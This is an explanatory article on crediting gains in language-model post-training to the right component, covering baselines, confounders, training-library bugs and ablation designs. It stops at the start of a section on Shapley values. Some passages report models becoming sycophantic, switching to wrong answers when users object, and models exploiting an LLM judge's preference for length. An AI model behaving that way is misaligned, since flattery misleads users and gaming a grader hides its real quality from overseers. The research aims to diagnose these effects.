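# Attributing gains in multi-component alignment pipelines to the right cause

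## What it means to credit a component with a gain

Developers first train a base language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and behave as they want. This later phase, known as post-training or alignment training, has several steps, and a research paper often changes more than one of them at once. When the resulting model scores better than an older one, the paper usually credits a particular change, such as a new loss function (the quantity that training reduces). Attribution means finding out whether that change caused the improvement.

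### The steps of a typical pipeline

The pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns a base model into the evaluated model, including the evaluation itself. A component is any part of the pipeline that developers can change separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the starting point by comparing two models' responses to a prompt about who was US president in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives the right name but then continues with jumbled, unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of the presidency, then stops.

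Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It trains the base model to imitate good example responses to a set of prompts, so that the model answers questions. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that later pipelines followed, used roughly 10,000 examples by Lambert's account. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them synthetic.

Developers next collect preference data. They gather two or more responses to each prompt and have people or another model mark the better one, which produces pairs of one chosen and one rejected response. They then train a reward model on these pairs to give any response a single score.

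Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then takes in the SFT model, the reward model and a further set of prompts. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Formally, it searches for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started.

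Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It takes in the SFT model and the preference pairs, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the starting model did.

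A single training stage can have several components. In the RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, an off-the-shelf reward model scores responses, a length penalty lowers the positive scores of over-long ones, and the GRPO algorithm does the optimising. If chat quality rises after that stage, any of these components or the choice of prompts could be the cause. Recipes have also come to include more parts. Lambert describes 2026 pipelines in which developers train separate specialist models, sometimes more than ten, and then distil them into one.

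The last components, prompting the finished model and grading its responses, are easy to forget because they involve no training. The grader is often an LLM judge (a language model that picks the better of two responses), as in the widely used benchmark AlpacaEval. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline model each respond to 805 instructions, the judge gives the probability that the evaluated model's response is better, and the average of those probabilities is the win rate. The paper also reports how one GPT-4 model's win rate changed when only a line in its prompt was different. The win rate was 22.9% when the prompt asked the model to be concise and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible. Many papers claim a new training method is better based on a much smaller difference.

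### With the component and without it

The textbook definition of a causal effect applies to pipelines almost unchanged. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, compare the outcome when someone takes an action with the outcome when they withhold it. In their example, a patient named Zeus receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. The transplant caused his death if he would otherwise have been alive. Nobody can observe Zeus both with and without the transplant, but a team with enough resources can run the training both with and without a component.

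An attribution is therefore a comparison between the pipeline with the component and the same pipeline without it, everything else held fixed. Write $Y(C, R)$ for the score of a pipeline, where $C$ is 1 if the component is present and 0 if it is absent, and $R$ stands for all the rest. The gain due to the component is

$$Y(1, R) - Y(0, R).$$

A claim that one component is better than another is incomplete without $R$, because the answer can change with $R$. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training algorithms by their accuracy on school mathematics problems, not by aligned behaviour. One of them was SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference model and averages over the length of the response. SimPO scored about ten percentage points below DPO with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, but two points above it with a model of 7 billion. Li checked the variation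 between repeated runs only at smaller sizes, so the two-point lead may be noise, but the ten-point deficit had certainly gone.

Holding "everything else fixed" also requires deciding whether to give each method the same settings or the same tuning effort. Li used the same model family, data, optimiser and learning rate for each preference method and changed only the loss. Of 20 versions of DPO, none beat the plain one by a statistically significant margin. This is good evidence about what happens when a developer switches to a new loss in an existing set-up, but weaker evidence about which loss is best after tuning. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran DPO over a dense grid of settings at several model sizes and concluded that developers need to tune it afresh for each model, dataset and evaluation goal. A method that loses under equal settings can therefore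 still win under equal tuning effort.

Even "the same settings" can mean different things for different methods. Li lists one value of $\beta$, 0.1. DPO multiplies $\beta$ by a quantity summed over the whole response, while SimPO multiplies it by an average per token (a word or piece of a word). For a response of a few hundred tokens, the same 0.1 will therefore typically have a very different effect in the two methods.

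A third version of the question takes computation into account. In Li's experiments, each reinforcement learning run used two GPUs and each of the other runs used one. The best reinforcement learning method beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters. A developer with a fixed budget would want to know what DPO scores with the same amount of computation, which the 8.9-point difference doesn't show.

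Or one can hold response length equal. Dubois and colleagues use a regression to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its outputs were as long as the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that a model has to produce some short and some long responses for the effect of length on its win rate to be estimated.

Response length raises a further difficulty, which Hernán and Robins illustrate with body weight. Suppose Zeus gains 20 kilograms because he stops exercising, and has a fatal heart attack at 49. Had he gained the same weight by eating more, he would not have had a fatal attack before 50. "The effect of gaining 20 kilograms" has no single value, because whatever changes his weight also has effects of its own. A team can likewise equalise response length with a prompt that asks for brevity, a penalty during training or a statistical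 adjustment afterwards, and the three may give different results.

None of these versions is the single correct one, but a paper causes confusion when it tests one and reports the result as an answer to another. In the related field of tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) finds that disagreements usually come from researchers studying different counterfactuals, and much less from the quality of their estimates.

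### Three claims that papers run together

A paper that reports a better score may claim that its whole recipe beats the old one, that a particular component caused the gain, or that the component works for the reason the paper gives. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

A fair comparison with a baseline is enough to credit the whole recipe with a gain. But as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) notes, a headline number compares a bundle with a baseline and does not show which part of the bundle produced the gain. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) gives a well-known case in which the credit went to the wrong part. A series of papers had reported improvements in language modelling from elaborate new network architectures. When other researchers tuned all the models on an equal footing, a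 plain LSTM, a design hardly modified since 1997, outperformed the newer ones. The reported scores were real, but they came from better tuning.

To show that a component caused the gain, a team needs to compare results with and without it, usually through an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces the component. This comparison doesn't show why the component helped. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of batch normalization, a technique for training neural networks. Its inventors attributed its benefits to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", but didn't define the term precisely enough to test the explanation. Later work suggested that the explanation may be wrong, but by then other papers had repeated it as fact. An ablation would not have revealed the problem, because removing batch normalization could make a network worse whatever the mechanism.

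Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, trace an unwanted change in behaviour through all these levels. They studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a factual question correctly but switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. In the openly documented OLMo 3 pipeline, the rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, then stayed about level through reinforcement learning, which points to the DPO stage. The team then ran DPO on separate parts of the preference data. One part, in which a large model wrote every chosen response and a small model of the same family wrote every rejected one, produced more sycophancy on its own than the full dataset did. Another, in which an LLM judge picked the chosen and rejected responses from the outputs of a pool of models, accounted for less than half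 of the increase.

So far this identifies a component, but not why it had its effect. The contrast between the two teacher models mattered, not examples in the data of a model caving in. With the large model's responses as the chosen ones, the rate of caving in was 35%, and with the labels reversed it was 0.6%. Training the model only to imitate the chosen responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did. A search of the data found only 11 conversations in which the user corrected a fact, and none showed the behaviour. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspect examples, of about 260,000, had only weak effects.

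Across 15 pairs of teachers, the ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate well ($R^2 = 0.76$ on a log scale). Larger teachers tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so the correlation can't by itself show which difference affects the student's rate. The label reversal is stronger evidence that the contrast between the teachers is the cause, but it also swaps all their differences at once.

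### Confounders, mediators and measurement error

Most wrong attributions come about in one of three ways, and a small invented example has room for all of them. A team proposes a new training method and compares it with DPO, using an LLM judge. The team tuned its own method over many runs and took the settings for DPO from an older paper. The new method also happens to produce longer responses. The causal arrows are:

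- method → quality → judge's verdict
- method → length → judge's verdict
- tuning → quality → judge's verdict

Tuning is a confounder because it affects the outcome and differs between the arms, and the method did not cause the difference. Hernán and Robins give a medical example in which the transplant patients happen to include proportionally fewer smokers than the other patients, so the two groups' chances of survival would differ even if the transplant did nothing. The remedy here is to tune both arms equally hard.

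Length is a mediator because the method changes it and it in turn affects the judge's verdict. The method really does raise the win rate this way, so whether to remove the effect of length depends on what the team means to claim. That effect belongs in the gain if the claim is "our method wins more often with this judge", but some or all of it has to come out if the claim is "our method gives better answers". The literature uses the terms loosely, and Dubois and colleagues call length both a confounder and a mediator. The distinction still matters because a team should always deal with a confounder, whereas adjusting for a mediator changes the question.

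Measurement error is the gap between the judge's verdict and the quality it is meant to measure. Random mistakes make the comparison less precise. A bias toward length for its own sake is more dangerous, because it favours whichever arm writes more and makes a difference in style look like a difference in quality. How much of the length effect counts as error depends partly on what people want. AlpacaEval at first left length uncontrolled because human raters in its data also tended to prefer longer responses. Later, models on the public leaderboard could exploit the judge's preference in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

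### What a wrong attribution costs

The most obvious harm from crediting the wrong component is wasted effort. Li estimates that model size affects mathematical accuracy by around 50 percentage points, learning from freshly generated responses instead of a fixed dataset by about 9, and the choice of loss function by about 1. These are rough figures from a single benchmark at equal settings, and one variant scored four points above plain DPO, though the difference did not pass the significance threshold. Still, researchers have produced many new preference losses, and if Li is even approximately right, much of that work went into the component with the least effect. Checking which component caused a gain also takes a lot of compute. Lambert reports that a single ablation run in research on large-scale reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours, which partly explains why teams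 skip ablations.

In safety work, a wrong explanation for a real, measured improvement can do harm because people rely on the explanation when they decide what to do next. OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), changes that had looked beneficial individually may have combined to weaken the reward signal that held sycophancy in check. The OLMo 3 case suggests how the same thing could happen with a deliberate safeguard. A developer who blamed sycophancy on bad examples would filter the preference data, find no instance of the behaviour left in it, and reasonably expect the next model to be free of the problem, but according to Blank and colleagues' results, that model would be nearly as sycophantic as before.

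## Making the baseline a fair comparison

A gain is the difference between the method's score and the baseline's, so an error that lowers the baseline's score by five points inflates the gain by the same amount. Researchers are also less likely to catch such an error than one in their own method, because the error makes their results look better. The best-documented cases come from training models to solve mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers, but alignment work uses much of the same training software and the same evaluation steps.

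A team that wants a sound baseline should:

1. Run it again instead of copying its score from an earlier paper.
2. Compare the new score with the one its developers published, and retrain the baseline in a second, independently written codebase. If the scores differ by more than repeated runs do, something differs between the set-ups, and the team should find out what before going on.
3. Give the baseline the same tuning budget as the new method.
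4. Evaluate both arms with the same prompt format, the same rule for extracting the final answer from a response, and the same sampling settings, such as the limit on response length and the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks each word).

Identical evaluation settings can still be unfair if they suit only one of the models being compared. After hundreds of training steps, a model will reliably put its answer where the grading script reads it, but the starting model may get the answer right and write it somewhere else. So the team should also look for settings under which the baseline does well.

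### Starting scores in seven reinforcement-learning papers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each response, usually by comparing its final answer with the correct one, and rewards the model if they match. In 2025 several papers reported large gains in mathematics from variants that gave the model little or no information about the right answers. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, several of them of this kind. Without running new experiments, it compared each paper's score for the starting model, before reinforcement learning, with official scores for Alibaba's Qwen models or with another group's standardised evaluation. In most of the papers, the starting score was so much lower than the outside score that Chandak and colleagues could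 not tell what the training had added. In quite a few, the trained model scored worse than the starting model had in the outside evaluation.

One of the seven comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, one of them random, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, gives the reported starting score as 49.4%, compared with 64.3% in the standardised evaluation. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 28.8 points, and rewarding any answer in the expected format raised it by 16.4. If the right starting score is 64.3%, those gains shrink to about 14 points and 1.5 points.

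These subtractions are rough because they mix two evaluation set-ups. The set-up that gave the starting model 64.3% might also have raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, in which case the original gains would stand. Checking this requires scoring both the starting model and the trained one in the better set-up, so Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and the individual responses behind each score. Qwen's developers published a score of 55.4% for the starting model, but it is for the full MATH test set and can't be used to check a score on MATH-500.

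Some of the outside scores also came from "few-shot" prompts, which show the model a few worked examples, while some of the trained models had answered without examples. Chandak and colleagues concede that this is not entirely fair, but argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat a prompt that requires no training. That seems right for the claim that the model now reasons better, but it doesn't bear on the narrower claim that training raised the score under one particular prompt.

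*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), another of the criticised papers, reports that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. An example in the paper shows that a low starting score can include failures to give any answer at all. Given an algebra problem, the starting model copies out the question and then repeats the word "Highlight" without answering. After 500 steps of training on a single problem, it puts an answer in the expected box, but finds only one of the three roots.

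The October 2025 version of the paper includes the comparison this example needs. Wang and colleagues trained another arm with a reward for any response from which the script could extract a final answer, right or wrong. Training on the single problem beat that arm by only 8.6 points, so rewarding the format alone could account for 29 of the 37.6 points gained. Averaged over six benchmarks, the lead was 7.0 points out of a gain of 18.1. The part of the gain that the format reward could account for may not all be formatting, since training with that reward may also change how the model solves problems, but it clearly isn't a benefit of the chosen problem.

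The Spurious Rewards team's closest thing to a reply is its follow-up to the first paper, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* (2025). The team acknowledges that papers report different starting scores because the model is sensitive to the prompt, but says that the original results held across several prompts. If so, a single badly chosen prompt doesn't explain the whole gain. But the follow-up also shows that a starting score means little without its prompt. When the team used lorem ipsum filler text as the prompt, the untrained 7B model scored 19.4 points higher than with Qwen's default prompt, a larger gain than training with a format reward had produced. Before the critique appeared, Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, had already accepted in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (2025) that much of the small-scale open research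 of this kind was partly about formatting.

For the other five papers, a blog summary of the critique, Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists the suspected faults:

| Paper | Suspected fault in the baseline |
|---|---|
| *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* | The starting model did not follow the answer format. In the usual format it outscored the trained model. |
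| *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* | The prompt had no worked examples and a poor answer format. The trained model did not beat the official few-shot score. |
| *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers* | The temperature was 0, which Qwen's documentation advises against. |
| *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* | The temperature was too low, at around 0.1. |
| *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* | The starting score was far too low, perhaps because of the temperature or prompt. |

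Chandak and colleagues describe their own diagnoses as guesses, and the summary is even less reliable. For example, it attributes the low baseline in the one-example paper to a temperature of about 0.1, but Wang and colleagues list temperatures of 0 for MATH-500 and 0.6 for the smallest benchmarks.

The evaluation budget can also differ between arms. A model that gets more attempts at each question, or is allowed a longer response, can score higher without having improved. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that such mismatches inflate many of the reported gains.

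### Two bugs in shared training software

Software bugs can also make a baseline unfair, and they are harder to spot in a paper than an odd temperature. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) examined "mixed-policy" methods, which blend SFT and reinforcement learning instead of running one after the other. Several papers had reported that these methods beat the usual sequence at mathematics. Limozin, Durech and colleagues found two bugs that had lowered the SFT scores many of those papers used for comparison.

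The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch of examples is too big for GPU memory, the software splits it into micro-batches. It computes a gradient for each (how the model's weights should change to reduce the loss), adds the gradients together, and passes the total to the optimizer, which updates the weights. To save more GPU memory, DeepSpeed can run the optimizer on the CPU, which means copying the gradients there. After a code change in September 2024, it copied only the first micro-batch's gradient. The GPU still added up the others correctly, but they never reached the optimizer. With eight micro-batches per step, seven-eighths of the data would have had no effect on the model, and training would still have finished as if nothing were wrong.

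The other bug affected the SFT loss, which should be averaged over all the response tokens in a batch. OpenRLHF, a training framework that uses DeepSpeed, averaged within each mini-batch first and then averaged the results. Suppose one mini-batch has 100 response tokens and another has 900. Each gets half the weight, so a token in the first counts nine times as much as a token in the second. The method came from pretraining code, where it does no harm because developers pack the data so that every mini-batch has the same number of tokens.

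The optimizer bug hurt only the baselines because the papers used different software for the two arms. They built the mixed-policy methods in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, and trained the SFT baselines in OpenRLHF or Llama-Factory, which both do. Early versions of verl also had the loss bug, and Limozin and colleagues corrected it in the two mixed-policy methods they reran as well as in the baselines.

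To measure each bug's effect, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in OpenRLHF with every combination of the two fixes, three times each with different random seeds. These are the average scores on six benchmarks, five of them in mathematics, with the standard deviation over the three runs:

| | Optimizer bug present | Optimizer bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss bug present** | 48.3 ± 0.8 | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
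| **Loss bug fixed** | 49.1 ± 0.9 | 54.0 ± 0.2 |

Fixing the optimizer adds 5.1 points if the loss bug is present and 4.9 if it isn't, an average of 5.0. Fixing the loss adds 0.8 or 0.6, an average of 0.7. The interaction, meaning the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate ones, is

$$(54.0 - 48.3) - (53.4 - 48.3) - (49.1 - 48.3) = -0.2.$$

If the twelve runs are independent, the standard error of the interaction is

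$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8^2 + 0.9^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.2^2}{3}} \approx 0.7,$$

and that of each average effect is half as large, about 0.4. The optimizer effect is therefore far beyond chance. The loss effect is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with so few runs, although Limozin and colleagues call the improvement measurable. They have better evidence that the fix steadied the training loss. As for the interaction, the data are consistent with none at all, but also with one of a point in either direction.

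SFT in verl scored 53.8, almost the same as the fully repaired OpenRLHF. Any of the earlier teams could have found the problem by training its baseline in the framework it already used for its own method, where the score would have been over five points higher. Another clue was that earlier papers had reported that Llama-3.1-8B couldn't follow the full system prompt, and had used a simpler one. After SFT without the bugs, the model followed the full prompt without trouble.

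With a working baseline, the ranking reversed. SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 53.2 for SRFT, the best of the five mixed-policy methods. SRFT stayed ahead on three tests outside the mathematical training data, 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the five methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one seed each. LUFFY scored 46.3 in the rerun and 50.1 in its own paper, a large difference that they leave unexplained. They argue that the baseline's lead is much larger than the variation between its runs, but they did not measure how much the mixed-policy methods vary. The result doesn't depend on the reruns, though, because 57.0 is higher than any average reported in the mixed-policy methods' own papers.

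The 22.2-point lead with Llama-3.1-8B is less certain. The best competing score there, 21.5, comes from a paper that used the simpler prompt, so the two results differ in prompt as well as method. But the two methods that Limozin and colleagues reran scored even lower, at 14.4 and 15.6, so the prompt probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

By Limozin and colleagues' formula, the full sequence with 500 reinforcement-learning steps would also take about twice as much computation as LUFFY, roughly 14 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. A version with only 50 steps took 3.6 × 10¹⁹, about half as many as LUFFY, and still averaged 55.6. That average is probably the fairest figure to quote for the corrected baseline. Mixed-policy training might still help a model that has already had proper SFT, but nobody had tested that.

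SRFT's developers trained their SFT baseline with poor settings. The learning rate was ten times lower than in the LUFFY and ReLIFT papers, and the batch size was twice as large. Limozin and colleagues got 48.3 with these settings, which matches the score with both bugs only by coincidence. They got 53.8 with the settings from the other papers, which were already published and so required no search. SRFT's published score on the same tests was 55.9, so its margin over SFT shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

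### Preference losses on an equal footing

Weak baselines distort comparisons of alignment methods in the same way. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with seven other losses that train on preference pairs, mostly by having LLM judges grade the models' chat responses. Two of these, ORPO and ASFT, normally replace the separate SFT stage with an SFT term in the preference loss. They also lack DPO's parameter $\beta$.

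In its original form, without a separate SFT stage, ORPO scored 14.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval with Llama 3.1 8B, while DPO, which had one, scored 23.4%. When Gorbatovski and colleagues gave ORPO an SFT stage and removed the SFT term from its loss, its score rose to 24.1%, though it still trailed DPO by about two points on the win rate without length control. ASFT gained much less, going from 14.5% to 16.4%.

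Adding the SFT stage while keeping the SFT term didn't improve ORPO, which scored 13.4%, slightly worse than before. ORPO's improvement therefore depended on removing the term, but it may also have needed the added stage. The comparison has no arm that removes the term without adding the stage, so we can't tell whether both changes were necessary.

Adding $\beta$ to the two losses and tuning it improved ORPO by another 3.5 points and ASFT by 8.3 in the main chat experiment with the same model. ASFT gained far more, 43 points, when a 3B model summarised Reddit posts. This brought its win rate to 87.2%, while the other seven losses scored between 90.2% and 92.6%. Without that tuning, ASFT would have appeared to fail at a task where all eight losses do well.

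One difference between the losses remained after tuning. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are "pairwise" losses, which depend only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and the rejected response. The other four are "pointwise" and push the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately. On ArenaHard, another benchmark with an LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons when trained with the pairwise losses and 13.5% to 17.3% with the pointwise ones. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, so the probability that all four pairwise losses would score highest by chance is 1 in 70, or 0.014. The groups also separated completely with Mistral 7B, and on mathematics problems with a 14B Qwen model, but not with the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Within the pairwise group, the confidence intervals on ArenaHard overlap. Li had found no variant significantly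 better than DPO at equal settings, and tuning each loss separately doesn't seem to have produced one either, though it does show that some variants are worse.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't change their order. In their explanation, this waste matters only when a task is neither very easy nor very hard for the model. That would explain why the gap appears only with some models and tasks, but it is still a hypothesis.

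### How equal the tuning has to be

The obvious objection to all this tuning is the amount of compute it takes. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days, or 15,600 GPU-hours, to compare losses on models of at most 14 billion parameters. That is already within the range Lambert gives for a single ablation run in large-scale reinforcement learning. Few teams have the compute to run a similar search for every arm at that scale.

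An equal search is also hard to define. The best $\beta$ for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.0003 for one loss and 1.0 for another, so values that suit one loss may not suit another. Methods also differ in how many settings they have. Trying six values for each of two settings takes 36 runs, and adding a third setting raises that to 216. Limiting every method to 36 runs gives the one with three settings a much coarser search, but running the full grid for each gives that method six times as many chances of a lucky high score.

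Gorbatovski and colleagues did not make the number of runs equal either. They report trying 7 combinations of settings for SimPO, 18 for DPO and 36 for a pointwise loss called NCA on Llama 3.1 8B. In total, the four pointwise losses got 112 combinations and the pairwise losses got 67. Extra tries can only raise a method's best score, so the pairwise losses did not win by getting more tuning. The result also held when they averaged each method's three best configurations, so a single lucky run is an unlikely explanation.

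A team that claims an improvement can give the baseline at least as many runs as the new method. If the new method still scores higher, extra tuning can't be the reason, though the comparison may understate the gain. The team should also publish the number of runs and the ranges it searched for each method, ideally with the best score so far after each run, so that readers who can do fewer runs can see which method would have been ahead.

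A team with compute for only a few runs should start from the best published settings for the baseline, which added 5.5 points in the SRFT case. But those settings may not carry over. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best $\beta$ for DPO was 0.1 with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and 0.003 with Llama 3.1 8B on chat, which supports Mahadik's advice to tune DPO again for each model and dataset. A few runs on either side of the borrowed value would show whether it is badly off. One more run in a second codebase would have exposed the DeepSpeed bug, which tuning within the first codebase was unlikely to reveal.

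## Designing ablations that separate the components

A fair baseline lets a team measure the gain from its whole pipeline. To find out which component produced the gain, the team has to train and score versions with some components missing, and its choice of versions limits what it can learn. The usual choices mislead, as the following example with two components and invented scores shows.

### Two components, four scores

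Suppose a team adds a new dataset, A, and a new loss, B, and gets these scores:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 20 | 23 |
| **With A** | 22 | 35 |

The full pipeline scores 35, 15 points more than the baseline. If the team removes one component at a time, the score falls to 23 without A and to 22 without B. The team would then credit A with 12 points and B with 13, for a total of 25, which is 10 more than the actual gain.

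The team could instead start from the baseline and add the components in order. If A goes in first, it gets 2 points and B gets 13, but if B goes in first, B gets 3 and A gets 12. The credits add up to 15 either way, but A's share is six times as large when A is added second. Readers can't see this effect if a paper reports only one order.

The cause of the trouble is the interaction between A and B:

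$$(35 - 20) - (22 - 20) - (23 - 20) = 10.$$

A alone adds 2, B alone adds 3, and using both adds another 10 that can't be credited to either one alone. Separating these effects requires all four scores, for neither component, A alone, B alone, and both. With two components, this takes at most one more run than a partial design, yet teams often stop at three. Gorbatovski and colleagues' test of ORPO included only three of the four combinations, so it couldn't show whether ORPO needed both changes.

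When the interaction is close to zero, as it was in Limozin and colleagues' study of two software bugs, removing a component and adding it alone give about the same estimate of its effect. When the interaction is negative, removing one component at a time understates the effect of both. Suppose A and B each raised the score from 20 to 34 alone and to 35 together. Removing either one would lower the score by only one point, but a team that dropped both because of that result would lower it by 15.

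The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or ratios. Suppose two safeguards each halve the rate of a harmful behaviour, from 20% to 10% alone and to 5% together. In percentage points, the second safeguard adds half as much as the first (5 points rather than 10), so the two look partly redundant. In ratios, they don't interact, because each halves the rate whether or not the other is present. Safety papers often report rates near zero, where the two scales differ most, so they should specify which scale they use.

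### When there are eight components

The number of possible pipelines doubles with every component. This table counts the runs each design needs, including the baseline and the full recipe:

| Design | Runs for *k* components | Runs for 8 | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add in order | *k* + 1 | 9 | The effects in any other order |
| Add each to the baseline separately | *k* + 2 | 10 | What each does alongside the others |
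| Remove each from the full recipe | *k* + 2 | 10 | What each does without the others |
| Add each and remove each | 2*k* + 2 | 18 | Which components interact with which |
| Fractional factorial | A chosen fraction of 2^*k* | 16, for example | Some effects, which it mixes together |
| Full factorial | 2^*k* | 256 | Nothing about these combinations, apart from noise |

Adding components one at a time makes an attractive table because every row improves on the last. In the ablation of DAPO, a 2025 reinforcement-learning recipe, the first addition is a filter for over-long responses, which raises the score on the AIME mathematics competition from 30% to 36% (*DAPO Reading Note*, 2025). Those six points are the filter's effect without DAPO's other improvements, so a developer who already has the others can't infer from this result whether the filter is worth keeping.

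Adding each component to the baseline separately cannot reveal an advantage that depends on two components together. Krishnamachari points out that experiments that change one factor at a time have this limitation.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested components both by adding them to a baseline and by removing them from the finished recipe, and the two methods gave different results. For each training run, they estimated a ceiling, the pass rate on mathematics problems that the run would approach with unlimited compute. Their recipe, ScaleRL, computes the model's final layer in 32-bit precision (FP32). Without this fix, the software that generates responses and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Adding the fix to the baseline raised the ceiling from 0.52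 to 0.61, but removing it from the finished recipe made little difference.

Three repeats of the full recipe put the margin of error for a ceiling at about 0.02, so the 0.09 gain is probably not noise. More likely, another component protects against the same numerical problem. Khatri and colleagues say that the fix brings large gains with older losses, so ScaleRL's newer loss, CISPO, is the obvious candidate. A run that reverted both the precision fix and the loss would test this. Differences in run length may also explain some of the disagreement. The additions used about 4,000 GPU-hours each and the removals 16,000, and the baseline became unstable beyond about 3,500.

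They kept the fix, and removing it from a larger model did hurt performance. A team that had run only the first set of ablations might reasonably have dropped it.

Khatri and colleagues list eight components in ScaleRL. A full factorial design at 16,000 GPU-hours per run would take about 4.1 million GPU-hours, ten times what they report for their whole study. Adding each component to the baseline and removing each from the full recipe uses less compute. If a component's two effects agree, interactions are unlikely to matter much. If they differ, as with FP32, the team can use its remaining runs to remove components in pairs.

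### What a fractional factorial mixes together

A fractional factorial design runs a structured subset of the combinations. It saves runs by giving up the ability to tell certain effects apart, and a third component in the invented example shows how. Let C do nothing at all. The full factorial now has eight runs, and one possible half of it consists of A alone (22), B alone (23), C alone (20) and all three together (35). Each component is present in two of these runs and absent from the other two, so the team can estimate its effect by subtracting one average from the other:

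- A: (22 + 35)/2 − (23 + 20)/2 = 7
- B: (23 + 35)/2 − (22 + 20)/2 = 8
- C: (20 + 35)/2 − (22 + 23)/2 = 5

C has no effect, but these four runs give it an estimated effect of 5 points. C is present only when A and B are both present or both absent, so its estimate includes half of the 10-point interaction between A and B. Statisticians call C's effect and this interaction aliases, and no analysis of the four runs can separate them. The other half of the factorial would give C an estimated effect of −5, and combining the two halves gives the correct estimate of zero.

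Larger fractions can make the aliases less harmful. With five components, a team can choose 16 of the 32 runs so that each component's own effect mixes only with the interaction of the other four, which is usually small. With only eight runs, some components' effects mix with pairwise interactions, as in the example. With eight components, 16 well-chosen runs keep each component's effect separate from the pairwise interactions, but the 28 pairwise interactions fall into seven groups of four, and the team can estimate only each group's total. A team should therefore work out the aliases before training anything and avoid mixing an effect it cares about with an interaction it expects to be large.

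Some combinations also make no sense, such as a reward model without an algorithm that uses its scores. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an automated research system that keeps a component's prerequisites in both arms of a comparison. If a new objective needs a new representation of the data, the system compares the representation plus the objective against the representation alone. The representation may not raise the score by itself, so the system tests it by checking for the property that the objective needs. If several design decisions work only together, the system tests and credits them as a group. In the invented example, that would mean reporting 15 points for A and B jointly.

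### Averaging over the orders

Some researchers want a single number for each component, and the Shapley value, from game theory, provides one. It averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could go in:

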